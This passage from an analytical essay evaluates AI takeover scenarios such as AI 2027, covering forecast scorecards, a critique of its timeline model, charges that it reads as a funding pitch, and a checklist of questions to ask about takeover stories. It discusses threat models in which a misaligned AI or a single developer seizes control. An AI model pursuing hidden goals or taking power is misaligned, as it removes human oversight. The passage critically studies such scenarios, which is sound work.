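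Revenue figures only partly support the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain's run rate reaches $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's actual run rate had passed $80 billion by the end of October. The scenario was therefore right that a developer could become rich this quickly, and its figure was even a little low. But OpenAI had been well ahead of Anthropic in 2025, so the same figures count against the idea of a stable leader.

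Survey forecasters also had trouble predicting these quantities. On average, they expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Their average forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating the benchmark scores should not change forecasters' views much as a group. People can agree about future test scores and still disagree about how close those scores would bring human-level AI.

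### What a score leaves out

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent review from April, sorts 53 predictions by status. It counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead and 10 as on track, or 51% in all. Another 4 are behind, 13 are "emerging" and 9 cannot be tested yet. Without the last two groups, the share that is confirmed, ahead or on track rises to 87% (27 of 31). Neither percentage gives more weight to the steps that a takeover needs.

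The scores for AI's contribution to research are also hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project scored its forecast of how much AI speeds up software research as far behind schedule. It explained to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario was published. The rate of improvement since then could be close to the forecast even though the score is poor.

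A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's February review pointed out that the group can check revenue and test scores, but cannot check a claim that an AI has the right goals until something goes badly wrong. Whether the AI has the right goals decides who rules at the end of *AI 2027*, so that part of the scenario is among the hardest to assess in advance.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-weight models would fade. So both forecasts overestimated how far the leaders would pull ahead of everyone else. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a takeover by one developer depends on that kind of lead.

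### The timeline model and its critics

The most detailed technical criticism of *AI 2027* comes from a computational physicist who in 2025 examined the equations and code of a supporting model. The model estimates when AI will be able to do a programmer's job at the leading companies. One version extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, starting from 15 minutes. It gives about 40% weight to a curve on which the length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

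If each doubling of the task length an AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, the AI can therefore do tasks of any length before the end of 2029, whatever task length it starts from.

The starting point hardly matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the goal is a task that takes a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. From 15 minutes, the curve gets there in about 37 months. From 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it gets there in about 45. An AI that could do practically nothing in 2025 would be only eight months late. (The full model also allows for uncertainty and for AI speeding up research, which changes the dates.)

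The physicist accepted that the curve might work as an approximation over a short period but found the arguments for it weak. He also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although few other numbers affect the result as much. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, checked the criticism for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with parts of it but removed one argument from the write-up and released a revised model in which the 10% could vary.

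Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its middle estimate for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. By then the group was using three methods, which extrapolate task length, revenue and AI's help with programming. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, the authors chose the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

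This criticism affects the dates much more than the sequence of events. If a superhuman programmer arrives in 2035 instead of 2027, the later steps could still follow. But governments and rivals would have eight more years to prepare, so the date affects how likely the ending is.

### Is it a funding pitch?

Another critic compared *AI 2027* to an OpenAI business plan. OpenBrain's American competitors fall behind, and in one ending the government closes their projects and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one can be made safe, so the safest outcome is also the one in which the American company wins. The critic thought a reader in government would come away more worried about China than about AI.

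Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they hope the events never happen and are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. A defender of the scenario said that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns, that OpenBrain could stand for any company, and that the text includes long passages on how its leaders might seize power. The critic admitted misreading one figure, having thought OpenBrain's research was 50% faster than its competitors', when in the scenario it is 50% faster than it would be without AI.

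Readers may not use the story as intended. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it. When an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. One critic took this as proof that the warning had failed. Another reader was encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

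The comparison with a business plan remains useful even if the authors are sincere. A developer raising money would like investors to believe that the leader will win everything, since that justifies a very high price for the leader's shares. The same belief might persuade officials to protect the leader. Neither effect shows the story is false, but readers can expect to hear it often from people who profit from it.

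### What scenarios are good for

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific predictions, but recommends stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague forecast is more likely to be right, but that working out one possibility in detail, even an unlikely one, gives people something definite to examine.

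One benefit of such stories is that the writer has to fill in every step. Someone who believes a company could take over the world may find, when writing out how, that the company runs out of money in the second month. Filling in the steps can also show that an idea that seemed absurd requires nothing strange. Tegmark gives enough figures for readers to see that Mechanical Turk was too small for the Omega Team's plan.

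Writing such stories also raises questions that nobody has asked yet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought about how chatbots would describe their own feelings only because he had reached the point in his 2021 story where people would be asking them. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings and later allow more interesting answers. He now thinks that guess was partly right.

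Scenarios can also help people find out where they disagree. Two people may argue about "fast takeoff" while meaning different things by it. If each writes a story, they may discover that they agree about the technology until 2028 and disagree only about whether the government would step in. The variant of *AI 2027* with close competitors helps in this way by changing the strength of OpenBrain's rivals and letting readers compare the results.

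Governments and armies use scenarios for practice. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) credits the strategist Herman Kahn with the phrase "ersatz experience" for what scenarios provide when there are no earlier cases to learn from, as with nuclear war. In a tabletop exercise, people play a president, a chief executive or a rival state, and a referee tells them how the situation changes after each decision. The players may do things that a lone writer would not think of. They may also discover practical problems, for example that nobody in the room has the legal power to switch off a data centre.

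Rehearsing a crisis does not guarantee a good response. Axios notes that many reports and war games had warned of a pandemic before COVID-19, yet the United States and other countries failed to act on them in time. Exercises are also a poor way to estimate probabilities. If players let the AI take over in seven games out of ten, the result reflects the referee's rules and the opening situation as much as the real world.

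For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK's Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for 2030 instead of one. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, highly capable but unpredictable open models spread to many users. In another, AI puts large numbers of people out of work, and in a third it falls short of expectations.

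A minister can test a policy against all five futures. Hiring people who know how to examine AI models would help in most of them, while handing one company the nation's computers would make sense in very few. But a short sketch of each future gives readers less to check than *AI 2027* does, and they can miss a gap when a single sentence covers several steps. Readers may also give each future a 20% chance, although nobody chose the five to be equally likely.

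### When a story moves the market

In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a story written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace many office workers, who then spend less. Companies respond to weak sales by cutting costs with still more AI, and the trouble spreads to lenders. Citrini said the story was a scenario, not a prediction.

On the next trading day, shares fell sharply in several companies named in the memo, including DoorDash and American Express. Investors were also reacting to tariff news and announcements from AI companies, so nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused. But the episode shows how a story can affect what it describes without being true. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense still has a reason to sell if she expects other people to believe it.

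The fall in share prices was therefore not evidence that AI would cause mass unemployment. It could have made part of the story slightly more likely if companies whose shares fell had cut staff to please investors. Investors' beliefs could have a stronger effect in a takeover scenario, because OpenBrain relies on investors who value it at far more than it has earned. If enough of them expect one winner, they might give a company the money it needs to become that winner.

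A story can also make the events it describes less likely. If *AI 2027* persuades governments to watch internal deployment more closely, the secret months in 2027 may never happen. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee about AI in September 2026, so the scenario's authors now have some chance of changing the events they forecast. A failed prediction will therefore be hard to grade, since it might mean that the authors were wrong or that somebody acted on the warning. Lifland and colleagues now forecast how fast AI would progress if nobody deliberately slowed it down. This makes their forecast clearer, but a government-ordered slowdown would leave it untested.

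### Questions to ask about a takeover story

1. Which events does the ending need? Remove the names, the dates and the exact votes, then see what is left.

2. How likely is each of those events, given that the earlier ones have happened? If the author offers a number, find out whether it comes from a measurement, a survey or a guess.

3. Who would have to do nothing? Rivals, courts, suppliers and employees all have reasons to resist a takeover. The story should explain why each of them fails, and "there was no time" is an adequate explanation only if the story also justifies its speed.

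4. What happens at half the speed? If everything takes twice as long and the ending stays the same, the story does not depend on a fast takeoff. If the ending changes, the evidence about speed matters more than anything else in the plot.

5. Does the AI do what its owner wants, and how would anyone in the story know? Rising profits don't settle it.

6. Which predictions can people check before it is too late, and do they concern the takeover itself? A correct forecast of revenue supports the story's account of income. A growing lead over rivals would be better evidence that one developer could end up in charge.

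7. What is the most believable story that starts in the same way and ends without a takeover? Someone who cannot write one may have found a strong argument, or may just not have tried for as long as the author did.

8. Who gains if people believe the story? A company seeking investors, an official seeking a larger budget and a campaigner seeking a ban could all use the same plot, so it is worth checking the steps that suit the person telling it.
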